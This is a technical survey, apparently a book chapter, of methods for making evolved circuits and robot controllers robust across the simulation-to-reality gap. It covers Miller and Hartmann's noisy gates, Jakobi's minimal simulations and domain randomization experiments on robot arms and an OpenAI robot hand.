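Noise in a circuit simulator raises the same questions. In 2001, Miller and Hartmann, in *Untidy Evolution*, evolved circuits from "messy" multiplexers. A multiplexer is a gate that passes on one of two inputs, a or b, depending on a control input c. The messy version computes

y = a(1 − c) + bc + mr

where r is a random number between −1 and 1 and m sets the strength of the disturbance for the whole circuit. With m = 0 and inputs of 0 or 1, this is an ordinary digital gate. Otherwise signals can take any value, and rounding to 0 or 1 happens only at the circuit's outputs.

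The circuits had to multiply two 2-bit numbers. There are 16 possible inputs, with four output bits each, so a perfect circuit gets 64 bits right. Miller and Hartmann evolved about 500 circuits at each of six noise levels, from m = 0 to m = 0.25. They scored every candidate with 15 sets of random values, one value per gate, and stopped a run when a circuit got all 64 bits right with every set. The description suggests that the values stayed constant while the circuit worked through its 16 inputs. If so, the 15 sets resemble 15 chips with slightly different gates, and what Miller and Hartmann call noise is variation between trials.

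Robustness took longer to evolve. Digital circuits needed an average of 2,000 generations, and circuits with m = 0.25 needed more than 30,000. When Miller and Hartmann retested the circuits with 50 new sets of values, the average score dropped only slightly. Some drop is expected because each run ended at the first circuit to pass 15 sets in a row, and a circuit that fails on one set in ten has a 21 percent chance of doing that.

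Noisier gates also led to smaller circuits. At m = 0.25, a single gate shifts a signal by at most 0.25, which rounding removes, but three gates in a row can shift it by up to 0.75, enough to turn a 0 into a 1. In tests with values of m up to 1, circuits that had evolved with more noise performed better, although each group's average stayed within about 1.5 bits of the overall average.

Miller and Hartmann then broke some gates by fixing their outputs at 1. Evolving small circuits with noise made no clear difference to how well they withstood these faults. Among circuits that used all 30 available gates, those evolved at m = 0.25 lost accuracy more gradually than digital ones as the number of broken gates rose from zero to six. To get circuits this large, they had to reward size and accept some circuits that were imperfect even before any gates were broken.

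Circuits evolved with broken gates as part of the fitness test were more fault-tolerant still, but evolving them took more computation. Canham and Tyrrell (2002) also included faults in the fitness test. In *Evolved fault tolerance in evolvable hardware*, they report that an oscillator evolved this way on an FPGA had a twelvefold gain in fault tolerance over a control oscillator. Hartmann, Haddow and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) evolved adders and multipliers in a simulator with both noisy signals and failing gates. NTNU's *Evolvable Hardware* page describes the aim as circuits that tolerate a given level of both.

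In another experiment, Miller and Hartmann drew the random values once, kept them for the entire run, and rewarded circuits for leaving gates unused. *Evolving messy gates for fault tolerance* reports that for values of m above 0.2, some runs found multipliers with only six gates, although the digital minimum for these gate types appears to be seven. At most about 6 percent of circuits were this small. One of them, evolved at m = 0.4, used gates whose fixed shifts ranged from −0.39 to 0.40. The gate formula was the same as before, but the search could exploit the random values because they never changed. Miller and Hartmann welcomed the result as evidence that evolution can exploit simulated physics, and compared it with Thompson's circuits. They tested these multipliers only with the random values used during evolution, and a new set would probably break a design that relies on particular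 shifts.

### What noise cannot stand in for

Noise that changes at every step cannot represent a fixed difference between chips, like the one that made Whitley and colleagues' handmade oscillator run faster on some chips than on others. Suppose a simulator gave each of the oscillator's 96 logic blocks a new random timing error of 3 percent every time a signal passed through. The errors would largely cancel within each trip around the ring, and almost completely over the roughly nine million cycles in a second. Two simulated chips would typically differ in frequency by about a ten-thousandth of a percent, so a circuit that worked only at one chip's exact speed would pass every test.

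Drawing a fixed value for each gate, as Miller and Hartmann did in their main experiments, comes closer to real differences between chips. But independent draws will rarely shift all the gates in the same direction, as a change in temperature can. Signals in their model also pass from inputs to outputs without delay, so the tests cannot show whether a circuit would still work if some gates responded more slowly than others.

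## Minimal simulations and the envelope-of-noise method

The light seeker that needed doubled noise led Jakobi (1997) to conclude, in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, that random variation has to differ from one trial to the next. He built a general method on that idea. He hypothesized that controllers which score reliably well in a simulator built this way will work on the real robot, even if the simulator is inaccurate and incomplete.

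Jakobi proposed the hypothesis in response to concerns about how long it takes to evolve robot controllers. Floreano and Mondada had needed 65 hours to evolve obstacle avoidance on a real Khepera, at 39 minutes per generation. Simulators are faster, but Matarić and Cliff argued in 1996 that an accurate simulator of a more complicated robot might take too long to write and run to be worth having. To save that time, Jakobi gave up most of the accuracy.

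### Two ways in which a simulator is wrong

Every simulator leaves out most of the world and models the rest inaccurately. Jakobi treated these as separate problems.

A simulator can leave out parts of the real world without harm if the controller never uses what the simulator has in their place. The designer therefore chooses a base set, a limited list of interactions between robot and environment to model, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. But a simulated robot needs some sensor reading wherever it goes, so the programmer has to fill the gaps with arbitrary values. These values, called implementation aspects, have no counterpart in reality. Jakobi called a controller "base set exclusive" if it relies only on the base set.

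The model of the base set will also contain errors, and a controller that tolerates them is "base set robust." Controllers that keep correcting their course usually tolerate more error than those that carry out a fixed sequence of movements. Jakobi counted a transfer as successful if the real robot reliably did its task, even if it moved differently from the simulated one. In 1995 he and his colleagues had instead scored how closely the two behaviors matched.

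The condition in J(design, condition) now has two parts, b for the base set and m for the implementation aspects. A controller is base set exclusive if J(controller, b, m) is the same for every m. It is base set robust if J stays high for every b in some range around the simulator's values. If the real robot's b lies in that range, a controller with both properties should do well on it, whatever takes the place of m there.

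Something missing from the simulator can disturb a controller that does not rely on it. For example, a slippery floor can send a robot into a wall even if its controller does not depend on the floor being slippery. The range of b therefore has to be wide enough to cover the effects of omissions as well as measurement errors. Jakobi left momentum out of his Khepera simulator because the robot was light enough for momentum's effects to count as modeling errors. He included it for a heavier robot.

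### The procedure

The method changes the simulator and leaves the evolutionary algorithm as it is.

1. The designer names a base set that is sufficient for the behavior and builds a simulator around a model of it.
2. Before each trial, the program redraws every implementation aspect at random, with enough variation that ignoring the aspect is the only dependable strategy.
3. Before each trial, the program also varies the base set slightly. The designer sets the range from an estimate of how wrong the model is.

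A controller's fitness is its average score over several such trials. The designer keeps only controllers that are reliably fit, which score high in every trial. Real sensors are noisy, so noise within a trial belongs to the base set, and its strength should change between trials like everything else. Domain randomization, the later counterpart in robot learning, also redraws a simulator's parameters between trials.

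An invented example shows how much variation the second step needs. Suppose one controller ignores an implementation aspect and always scores 80, while another scores 100 when the aspect has the value it relies on and 20 otherwise. If the aspect has that value in a fraction p of trials, the second controller averages 20 + 80p, which is more than 80 only if p is above 0.75, so moderate variation is enough to eliminate it. But if the second controller scored 75 in the unfavorable trials, it would average 75 + 25p and win whenever p was above 0.2. Mild dependence is harder to remove, although it also does less harm on the real robot.

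### A T-maze without a junction

Jakobi first tried the method on a memory task. A Khepera robot drives down a corridor and passes a lamp on its left or right. At the end it reaches a T-junction, where it has to turn toward the side the lamp was on.

A Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in the maze they give the same readings as in an endless straight corridor. Jakobi therefore modeled only such corridors and left out the junction. After the simulated robot had driven a set distance down one corridor, the program turned it 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of a second, facing the wall. As in the real maze, the robot then had a wall in front of it and open corridor on both sides.

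The simulator differed from the real maze behind the robot, where it had a continuous wall instead of the opening to the first corridor. Jakobi treated this false stretch of wall, and about 5 cm on either side of it, as an implementation aspect. When the sensors faced it, they returned their maximum value in some trials and a low value or random values in others.

The whole simulator consisted of about 300 lines of C and two tables. A table of 72 numbers gave the robot's horizontal and vertical movement for 36 headings. Another, of 80 numbers, gave a rough distance to the wall for each of the eight sensors at ten headings. Since a real sensor responds to a whole arc and not just a single line, Jakobi shortened the true distance d, in centimeters, to

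10 + (d − 10)/3

so that a wall 25 cm away counted as 15 cm away. He chose the 3 "fairly arbitrarily and without accurate measurement," unlike the fitted constants of the 1995 simulator.

At the start of each trial, the program drew new values for the following features.

| Feature | Values | Part of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the lamp | left or right | implementation aspect |
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm | implementation aspect |
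| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm | implementation aspect |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm | implementation aspect |
| Starting angle | within 22.5° of straight ahead | implementation aspect |
| Readings from the false back wall | maximum, low or random | implementation aspect |
| Error in wheel speed | up to 1 cm per second either way | base set |
| Shortened distance at which a sensor reads zero | 7.1 to 10.1 cm | base set |
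| Shortened distance at which a sensor reads its maximum | 4.1 to 6.1 cm | base set |

Some of these implementation aspects exist in reality, such as the width of a corridor. But the task did not specify a particular width, so the controller was not supposed to depend on one.

Each evaluation averaged ten trials of 15 simulated seconds. A trial's score was the distance traveled, plus 100 for a correct turn. A controller that ignored the lamp and turned at random had a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten turns right in an evaluation, and a run of 1,000 generations included about 300,000 evaluations. The algorithm scored both parents again whenever they produced offspring, which made it harder for a lucky controller to keep its place. A run of this length took about four hours on a workstation, and the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months.

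Jakobi loaded a typical network onto a real Khepera and ran 60 trials in a row, 20 in each of three corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot turned the correct way all 60 times. The narrowest corridor was 2 cm narrower than any in the simulator, so the controller also worked at a width outside the simulated range. A network that failed more than one time in 20 would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding 60 times in a row.

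### The triangle and the square

The second experiment used a robot that hangs from a gantry over a small arena and moves like a wheeled robot with a camera. In 1994, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had evolved controllers for it on the hardware itself, which took about 36 hours. The robot had to approach a white paper triangle on a black wall and avoid a white square. It succeeded about 80 percent of the time, but only in certain lighting, and failed if someone opened the laboratory blinds. The controllers failed completely when the researchers hung up lamps that flashed at different frequencies, which they called the "disco lights."

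The lamps made the brightness of any single point in the camera image nearly unpredictable. Jakobi found that, on a scale from 0 to 15, it was almost always between 0 and 13 for points on the black walls and 14 or 15 for points on the white shapes. His base set consisted of this regularity and the way the robot moves. Points on the floor or ceiling could return anything from 0 to 15, so a controller could learn nothing from them.

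The exact value within each range was an implementation aspect. At the start of each trial, the program chose whether the values would change at random over time, change only when the robot turned, or stay constant. The values flickered in some trials but not in others, so a controller could not depend on flicker or its absence.

The program also varied the base set, because the real machine was in poor condition. Its mirror was warped and misaligned, its drive belts were loose, and its rollers slid instead of rolling. Jakobi tilted the simulated view by a random 1 to 8 degrees, shifted the corners of the shapes sideways by up to 5 cm, and changed the robot's momentum from trial to trial.

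Jakobi tested one evolved network 200 times on the real robot with the lamps flashing. The robot reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with it on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One failure happened while someone was polishing the rails and Jakobi's body blocked the lights, and another had no clear cause. In the other three, the robot started from the position furthest from the triangle, missed it on its first turn and ran out of time.

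Jakobi changed the controllers as well as the simulator, so some of the improvement from 80 percent to 97.5 percent may be due to the new controllers. He began with the networks and genetic algorithm of 1994, but run after run failed to produce a reliable controller in the more varied simulator. He then switched to networks that could grow during evolution.

The two experiments also leave it unclear how much of the random variation was necessary, because Jakobi did not report evolving controllers in the same simulators without it. In each task, the success count comes from a single network, so it is better evidence of that network's reliability than of how often the method works.

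### A robot with sixteen motors

In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi applied minimal simulation to an eight-legged robot about 30 cm long, with two motors per leg. The robot had to walk forward, turn away from obstacles that its infrared sensors detected, and back away from anything that touched its bumpers. A full simulator would have to compute what happens when legs collide, pull in different directions, or let the robot's belly drag on the ground. None of this happens when the robot walks properly, so Jakobi modeled only proper walking.

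To calculate the speed of each side of the robot, the simulator multiplied each leg's movement by a factor that ran from 0 for a fully raised leg to 1 for a fully lowered one, and added up the results. Suppose two legs on one side push the robot forward by 0.1 units each while the other two swing the opposite way by 0.1. With the pushing legs 80 percent lowered and the swinging legs 20 percent lowered, the side advances by

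0.1 × (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.12

The simulated robot advances by 0.2 when the pushing legs are fully lowered and the others are fully raised. The formula is wrong for partly raised legs, since a real leg in the air cannot move the robot at all. But a controller gained the most fitness by moving the legs in the way the formula described correctly. It also lost fitness if the robot was unstable or its belly touched the ground.

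Here Jakobi designed the fitness function so that exploiting the false parts of the simulator did not raise fitness, whereas in the T-maze he made those parts unreliable. He found no need to vary the model at random, so the experiment supports the idea of a small base set but is not evidence for randomization.

Almost every run produced reliably fit controllers within about 3,500 generations, or 14 hours of computing. Jakobi reported that the controllers walked and avoided obstacles satisfactorily on the real robot, but gave no success counts. An early programming error had applied the stability penalty practically at random, but evolution still produced controllers that worked on the robot, so the penalty was evidently not essential.

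Jakobi acknowledged that this approach may be no use for many robots. The designer may not know in advance which movements will succeed, or those movements may be as hard to model as the rest.

### What the designer has to notice

The second step protects only against implementation aspects that the designer has identified, and Jakobi warned that these can be "subtle and hard to spot." His example is a sensor that returns values between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. A programmer might model this by always returning 7. That value is within the real range, but a controller could learn to recognize the direction by the number 7 and would then fail on a real sensor. If the designer misses such an aspect, it stays the same in every trial, and the search can adapt to it as Thompson's first circuit adapted to one chip.

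Redrawing an aspect may also leave something constant. If the false wall had returned random readings in every trial, a controller could have recognized the junction by the jitter. Mixing random readings with steady ones prevents this. Jakobi conceded that it might be very difficult to make sure all versions of an aspect have nothing in common. He argued that, with enough variation, it would be much harder to evolve controllers that exploit what the versions still shared than controllers that ignore the aspect.

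That is a judgment about what a search is likely to find, and a more powerful search might find more. In an earlier version of the article, *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (March 1997), Jakobi made the stronger claim that reliance on the base set was "the only way" for a controller to be reliably fit. In the published article, he changed this to "the only practicable way."

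Jakobi also repeated a well-known story about a military neural network that seemed to detect tanks in photographs. All the photographs with tanks were taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network could tell them apart by the light. Jakobi claimed that such a network could not evolve in a minimal simulation. He was partly right, because a simulator contains no morning light unless someone programs it, but a controller can exploit an accidental regularity in the code just as the network could exploit the light.

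### From robots to circuits

Jakobi developed the method for robot controllers, in the same research group at Sussex as Thompson. In a footnote he suggested that other branches of engineering could adapt it if they needed fast simulators. For a circuit, the base set might consist of the logical functions of the gates and an external clock. The delay of each gate and the coupling between neighboring cells would then be implementation aspects. Miller and Hartmann's messy gates resemble Jakobi's method in one respect, since each circuit had to work with 15 different sets of random disturbances.

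Evolution in such a simulator could favor a clocked design like the tone discriminator of 2000, but it could not produce the 1996 circuit, which depended on effects that nobody would have put in the base set. Jakobi accepted this limitation. He cited Thompson's circuit as a "beautiful example" of evolution using whatever its surroundings offer, and noted that a minimal simulation prevents this. The benefit is that the resulting controllers don't depend on irrelevant details of one environment.

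### How much variation a search can stand

More variation makes a reliably fit controller more likely to work in reality, but it also makes such a controller less likely to evolve. Jakobi's only guidance was that designers should base the amount of variation on how inaccurate they thought the model was. A quarter of a century later, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, observed that experimenters still chose the ranges by intuition, and proposed a way to measure how variation affects selection.

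The program evaluates a population of s robots twice, under independently drawn conditions, and ranks the robots each time. The impact of variation is

IV = average of |r₁ − r₂| / (s − 1)

where r₁ and r₂ are a robot's two ranks. If the conditions make no difference, the rankings agree and IV is 0. If the scores reflect only luck, IV is about 0.333. In a population of 40, for example, a robot that falls from first place to fourteenth contributes 13/39, or one third. Carvalho and Nolfi also express the result as the share of that maximum that remains, (0.333 − IV)/0.333, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio.

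They evolved controllers for five simulated walking and jumping robots, with ten runs per setting. When they varied the starting joint angles with a spread of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the ratio was 25 percent for a one-legged hopper and 3 percent for a humanoid. The hopper still learned to move effectively, but the humanoid failed to walk. When they reduced the spread to 0.03 radians, the humanoid walked in most runs. Evolution can evidently make progress even when chance strongly influences the rankings, but not when chance determines them almost completely.

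The robots tolerated noise in their motor commands much better than variation in their starting posture. Carvalho and Nolfi argue that this is because a robot can correct small disturbances as it moves, while a bad starting posture affects it all at once.

One of the reward functions gave a bonus for every time step without a fall, and many robots learned to stand still and collect it. Strong motor noise also made the search less likely to get stuck on this behavior. In the three tasks that Carvalho and Nolfi tested, robots evolved with strong motor noise did better than those evolved with weak noise, even when the final test used weak noise.

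Averaging over more trials, which should make the rankings more accurate, had mixed results. With up to ten trials per evaluation, three of the five robots improved, one showed no significant change, and a two-legged walker got worse. Carvalho and Nolfi suggest that many trials may favor mediocre but dependable strategies. That would be a drawback of selecting for reliable fitness, as Jakobi's method does.

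A high IV can be a sign that the variation is too strong for evolution to make progress. Experimenters can't tell from IV whether the variation is wide enough to include the real robot, and Carvalho and Nolfi tested their controllers only in simulation.

Stanton, in *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, looked for a substitute that didn't require the designer to choose which parts of the simulator to vary. He added random noise to the connection weights of a controller's neural network each time the program built the network. He evolved controllers for a simulated four-legged robot that had to climb over a wall, keeping friction constant, then tested them with friction that changed randomly between trials. Controllers evolved without weight noise performed significantly worse under the changing friction, but those evolved with it did not.

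In a randomly chosen pair of test runs with changing friction, the controller evolved with weight noise did better about 76 percent of the time. The figure was 75 percent with constant friction, so most of the advantage was not specific to the new conditions. Stanton used random friction as a stand-in for the reality gap and did not use a real robot.

Stanton concluded that weight noise may replace Jakobi's variation of the base set, but acknowledged that he had not shown the same for implementation aspects. There is reason to doubt that it could, because weight noise makes a controller tolerate small changes to its own network, but the controller can still use a false wall as a landmark if it looks the same in every trial.

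## Domain randomization: training across many simulators

From about 2015, researchers who trained robots in simulation returned to the idea of randomly varying the simulator's properties between trials. Muratore and colleagues (2019) date the idea to at least 1995, the year of the Khepera experiment. The later researchers may not have known that history. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) does not cite Jakobi, and the earliest work on randomized physics it mentions is from 2015. In that work, Mordatch and colleagues planned a humanoid robot's movements so that one plan would work under several versions of the robot's physics.

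Jakobi had simulated as little as possible. The newer experiments mostly used a general physics engine and varied a large number of its settings.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training in simulation looks for the policy parameters θ with the highest J(θ, ξ₀), where ξ₀ is one fixed list of simulator parameters. Domain randomization replaces ξ₀ with a probability distribution p(ξ) and looks for

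max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

J already averages over the randomness within a run, such as sensor noise, and domain randomization also averages J over simulators. In most experiments, the designer defines p(ξ) by giving each parameter a range, and the program draws each value independently.

The training loop has five steps.

1. The program draws ξ from p(ξ) and sets the simulator's masses, friction and other properties accordingly.
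2. The current policy controls the simulated robot for one episode, while these properties stay fixed.
3. The program records what the policy sensed, what it did and what reward it received.
4. After collecting many episodes, each with its own ξ, the program adjusts θ slightly in the direction that should increase the reward.
5. The loop starts again with new draws and the adjusted policy.

Jakobi's evolutionary algorithm scored every T-maze controller on ten trials before comparing it with others. The loop above never needs to score one policy in many simulators, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

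∇E[ J(θ, ξ) ] = E[ ∇J(θ, ξ) ]

Each episode therefore gives a rough estimate of the direction in which θ should move, and the errors largely cancel over many episodes. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used 128 episodes per adjustment and made about 8,000 adjustments, which took eight hours on a 100-core cluster.

Drawing simulators at random makes it harder to judge an action, since a low reward may come from a bad action or from an unfavorable simulator. Peng and colleagues reduced this problem with a second network that estimates future reward from inputs that include the true value of ξ. This network can use ξ because it is needed only during training, whereas the policy must run on a real robot, where the true value is unavailable.

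Because the objective is an average over simulators, a policy can score well while failing in a few rare ones. Robust reinforcement learning, covered later, optimizes for the worst cases instead.

Designers randomize both appearance and dynamics. Appearance includes textures, lights and cameras, which change what the robot sees but not what its actions do. Dynamics includes mass, friction, delay and anything else that changes the effect of an action. A policy can usually ignore a table's color, but it may need to account for an object's weight, because heavier objects need a harder push.

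### Locating objects from unrealistic images

Tobin and colleagues randomized appearance. They trained a neural network to output the coordinates of an object on a table from a single webcam image. All the training images for this task came from a physics engine's built-in renderer, which isn't designed for photorealism.

For every image, the program gave each surface a random plain color, a gradient between two colors or a checker pattern. It varied the lights, moved the camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, and added up to ten distractor objects. The target's color was random too, so the network could recognize it only by size and shape. Jakobi had applied the same reasoning to implementation aspects.

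The researchers then tested the networks on 480 real photographs of eight geometric objects. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. They tried six combinations of training settings for each experiment and reported the best network's results, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

They removed one kind of variation at a time to find out which mattered. The table gives the average error on real photographs, in centimeters.

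| Training images | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variation | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

A network trained without distractors still located a lone object well, but its error was almost five times as large when other objects were present. Presumably it had learned to output the position of whatever was on the table, which was always correct in training.

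Accuracy fell markedly when the training images used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures and lighting. With 1,000 sets, training on 10,000 images gave about the same accuracy as training on 1,000, even though the 10,000 images showed the objects in ten times as many positions.

Finally, Tobin and colleagues connected two of the networks to a robot arm with standard motion-planning software. The arm picked up the target in 38 of 40 trials, some in heavy clutter. Another network, trained to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, guided the arm to the can among other groceries in 9 of 10 trials.

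Sadeghi and Levine had already flown a real quadrotor in 2016 with a policy trained on varied simulated scenes. They used about 200 textures, most of them realistic, and the quadrotor only had to avoid collisions, which takes less precision than grasping. The experiment with the checkered objects showed that the images did not have to look real at all.

### Pushing a puck

Peng and colleagues randomized dynamics. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a random target on a table, and the policy received a reward only when the puck was within 7 cm of the target.

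The program drew random values for 95 parameters for each episode. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter to four times its default value, joint damping from a fifth to twenty times its default, and the puck's mass from 0.1 to 0.4 kg. Friction, the height of the table and the strength of the arm's position controller also varied. Sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step.

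The researchers calibrated the simulator very little, and the same commands moved the joints of the real and simulated arms quite differently. They compared four policies, including a recurrent network, which carries memory from each step to the next.

| Policy | Success in varied simulators | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, given the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
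| Randomized, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The fairest test of randomization compares the last two rows, since neither policy had memory. The policy trained with randomization succeeded in 8 of 12 trials and the one trained without it in none of 10, a difference that is hard to attribute to luck. The evidence that memory helped on the real arm is weaker. The policy with memory failed in 3 of 28 trials and the one without memory in 4 of 12. If both were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in ten.

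The policy with memory also coped with a change the simulator did not include. It still succeeded 91 percent of the time when the researchers taped a packet of chips under the puck, which reduced the puck's friction and altered its contact with the table.

Peng and colleagues then trained more policies with memory, each with one kind of variation switched off. Success on the real arm fell to 64 percent with fixed arm masses, 48 percent with fixed puck friction, 29 percent with a fixed time between actions, and 25 percent without sensor noise. Fixing the timing lowered success more than fixing the masses did, even though the timing variation added an average of only 1 to 8 milliseconds to a 40-millisecond step, while the masses varied sixteenfold. A policy trained with exact intervals can depend on them, much as the Khepera controller evolved without noise depended on exact 90-degree turns.

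### A robot hand

In-hand manipulation is much harder to simulate than pushing, because several fingers constantly touch and release the object. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy at OpenAI to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand. Twenty motors move the hand's 24 joints by pulling on tendons. Whenever the block came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target orientation, the program set a new target. A trial's score was the number of targets the hand reached in a row before it dropped the block or ran out of time, up to 50.

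Here the researchers did calibrate the simulator and centered many of the ranges on the measured values. The block's dimensions varied by up to 5 percent either way, friction by up to 30 percent and masses by up to 50 percent. Joint damping ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its calibrated value.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also chose the policy's inputs with the simulator in mind. They withheld readings from the hand's fingertip touch sensors, which would have been difficult to model because they depend on air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact. They also withheld the noisy joint-angle measurements. Withholding an input achieves Jakobi's aim for randomization more strictly, because a policy can't rely on readings it never receives.

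For the main comparison, the researchers trained five policies with different parts of the variation removed. They tested each policy ten times on the same real hand, alternating between policies in case the hand's condition changed.

| Training simulator | Median targets in a row | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All variation | 13 | 18.8 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No variation in physical parameters | 2 | 3.5 |
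| No added effects such as delay and backlash | 2 | 3.5 |
| None of these | 0 | 1.1 |

Scores varied widely between trials. The policy trained with all variation scored 50 in its best trial and 1 in its worst, so the gap between the first two rows may be due to chance. The gap between those two rows and the others is much clearer. Training with sensor noise seemed to matter more when cameras replaced the precise motion-tracking system. With cameras, the median was 11.5 for a policy trained with noise and 3.5 for one trained without it.

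In the randomized simulator, the full policy reached a median of 50, so the real hand was evidently harder than a typical draw from p(ξ). One reason was that the edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole that no version of the simulated hand had. The policy also managed only a few rotations in a row with a ball, perhaps because the program did not vary any parameters that govern rolling.

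### Effects the simulator lacked

Varying a parameter helps only if the simulator has that parameter. For example, the physics engine applied forces directly to the joints, so it had no tendons that could go slack. Andrychowicz and colleagues added simple models of several such effects to the simulation.

Backlash is the slack in a mechanism that has to be taken up before anything moves. The program represented the slack in each joint's tendons with a number between −1 and 1. A command that reversed direction first moved this number toward the opposite limit, and the joint responded only once the slack was gone. The amount of backlash varied around measured values from one episode to the next.

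To imitate delays, the program picked motors at random at the start of each episode, each with a 50 percent chance, and sent them the policy's commands one step (about 80 milliseconds) late. The length of the steps also varied at random.

Motion tracking sometimes loses sight of a marker on a finger. The program therefore froze a simulated marker's position for a second at random, with a probability of 0.2 per second, and also whenever another finger or the block came close enough to hide it.

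These additions imitated known faults. To cover everything else, the program pushed the block with random forces that faded over time and did not represent any particular phenomenon. The chance of a new push at each step was fixed within an episode but varied between episodes from 0.1 to 10 percent. The pushes penalized grips that held the block securely only if nothing disturbed it.

A year later, a larger OpenAI team added a more elaborate disturbance. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, created a small neural network with random connection weights at the start of each episode. It received the positions of the fingers and the cube, and interfered with the policy's commands:

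executed action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × random network's action

The random network also pushed and twisted the cube. α sets the strength of the interference. Because the network kept its weights for the whole episode, it responded to similar situations in similar ways, as a mechanical fault might but purely random forces would not.

Akkaya and colleagues also tried training the second network to make the policy fail. Policies trained against random networks did better when moved to other simulators, which the team attributed to the greater diversity of the disturbances. The comparison did not include the real hand.

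### The Rubik's cube

Akkaya and colleagues used the same model of hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary solver program computed which faces to turn, so the policy only had to turn the top face by 90 degrees or flip the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

The ranges now grew during training. Training began with a single calibrated simulator, and the program widened each range when the policy performed well at the edge of that range. The best policy trained for several months.

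In each of ten trials, the hand started with a solved cube and had to apply a fixed scramble requiring 43 successful moves, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled cube. The best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six trials and all of it in two, and in another it stopped one move short. In these trials, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When cameras had to supply the angles as well, the policy reached the halfway point in two trials and never finished.

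A policy trained for two weeks with the fixed ranges of 2018 managed a median of two moves, and one trained for the same two weeks with automatic ranges managed only three. Comparing the fixed-range policy with one trained for much longer on automatic ranges therefore exaggerates the benefit of the automatic ranges. The success with the cube came from wide ranges and very long training together.

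The vision system gives a cleaner test of randomized appearance. When trained without randomized appearance, the network estimated the cube's orientation with an average error of 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With it, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. The network trained without randomization did better in simulation, so nobody could have detected the problem from its simulated scores.

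More accurate modeling also helped, so the simulator's accuracy evidently still mattered even with randomization. On a simplified cube with two moving faces, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face turns on the real hand. A policy trained after the team had modeled the tendons better and recalibrated the joints averaged 14.3.

Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 policy, unchanged, on their updated equipment, and its median fell from 13 targets to 2. They had since modified the hand, for instance by extending the rubber on its fingertips. Although the policy had been trained across thousands of simulated hands, it had apparently come to suit one particular real hand.

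The tuning process offers a plausible explanation. In 2018 the researchers manually adjusted the ranges over several months, checking the results on the robot and keeping the adjustments that helped. This was a slow search in which every test took place on the same robot hand, much as Thompson's evolutionary algorithm had searched on a single chip.

### Tolerating the variation or identifying it

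A policy can do well across many simulators either by using one behavior that works in all of them or by identifying during the episode which kind of simulator it is in and adapting.

Suppose, for example, that half the simulators contain a light puck and half a heavy one. A gentle push scores 1.0 with the light puck and 0.2 with the heavy one, a hard push scores 0.2 with the light puck and 1.0 with the heavy one, and a medium push scores 0.7 with either. A policy that must always push the same way does best with the medium push, which averages 0.7. A policy with memory could nudge the puck, observe how far it slides, and choose the right push. If the nudge lowers the score by 0.1, this policy averages 0.9.

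In symbols, for policies without memory,

max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≤ E[ max over θ of J(θ, ξ) ]

The left side is the best score of a single compromise policy, here 0.7, and the right side is the average score of specialists given ξ in advance, here 1.0. With memory, one policy can approach the right side, but it needs time to identify ξ.

Antonova and colleagues (2017) trained a policy without memory to pivot an object in a robot's gripper while friction and delays varied randomly, and the policy worked on a real robot. Yu and colleagues built a separate module that estimated the physical parameters and passed them to the policy. According to Peng and colleagues, that work showed transfer only between simulators. A recurrent policy doesn't need a separate module because it can learn to store useful information about the dynamics in its memory.

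The robot hand provides the best evidence that policies use memory to identify the environment they are in. In the experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, a policy with memory reached a median of 13 targets on the real hand, while two versions without it reached medians of 3.5 and 3. These results were collected at different times, so changes in the hand may explain part of the gap. However, in a simulator without randomization, where there was no variation to identify, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and performed equally well.

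The researchers also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average. After five seconds of handling, the network was right 80 percent of the time, although the policy had not been explicitly trained to store the block's size. For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues found that predictions of size were more than 80 percent accurate, but predictions of mass were only 50 to 60 percent accurate, little better than chance. Mass probably matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

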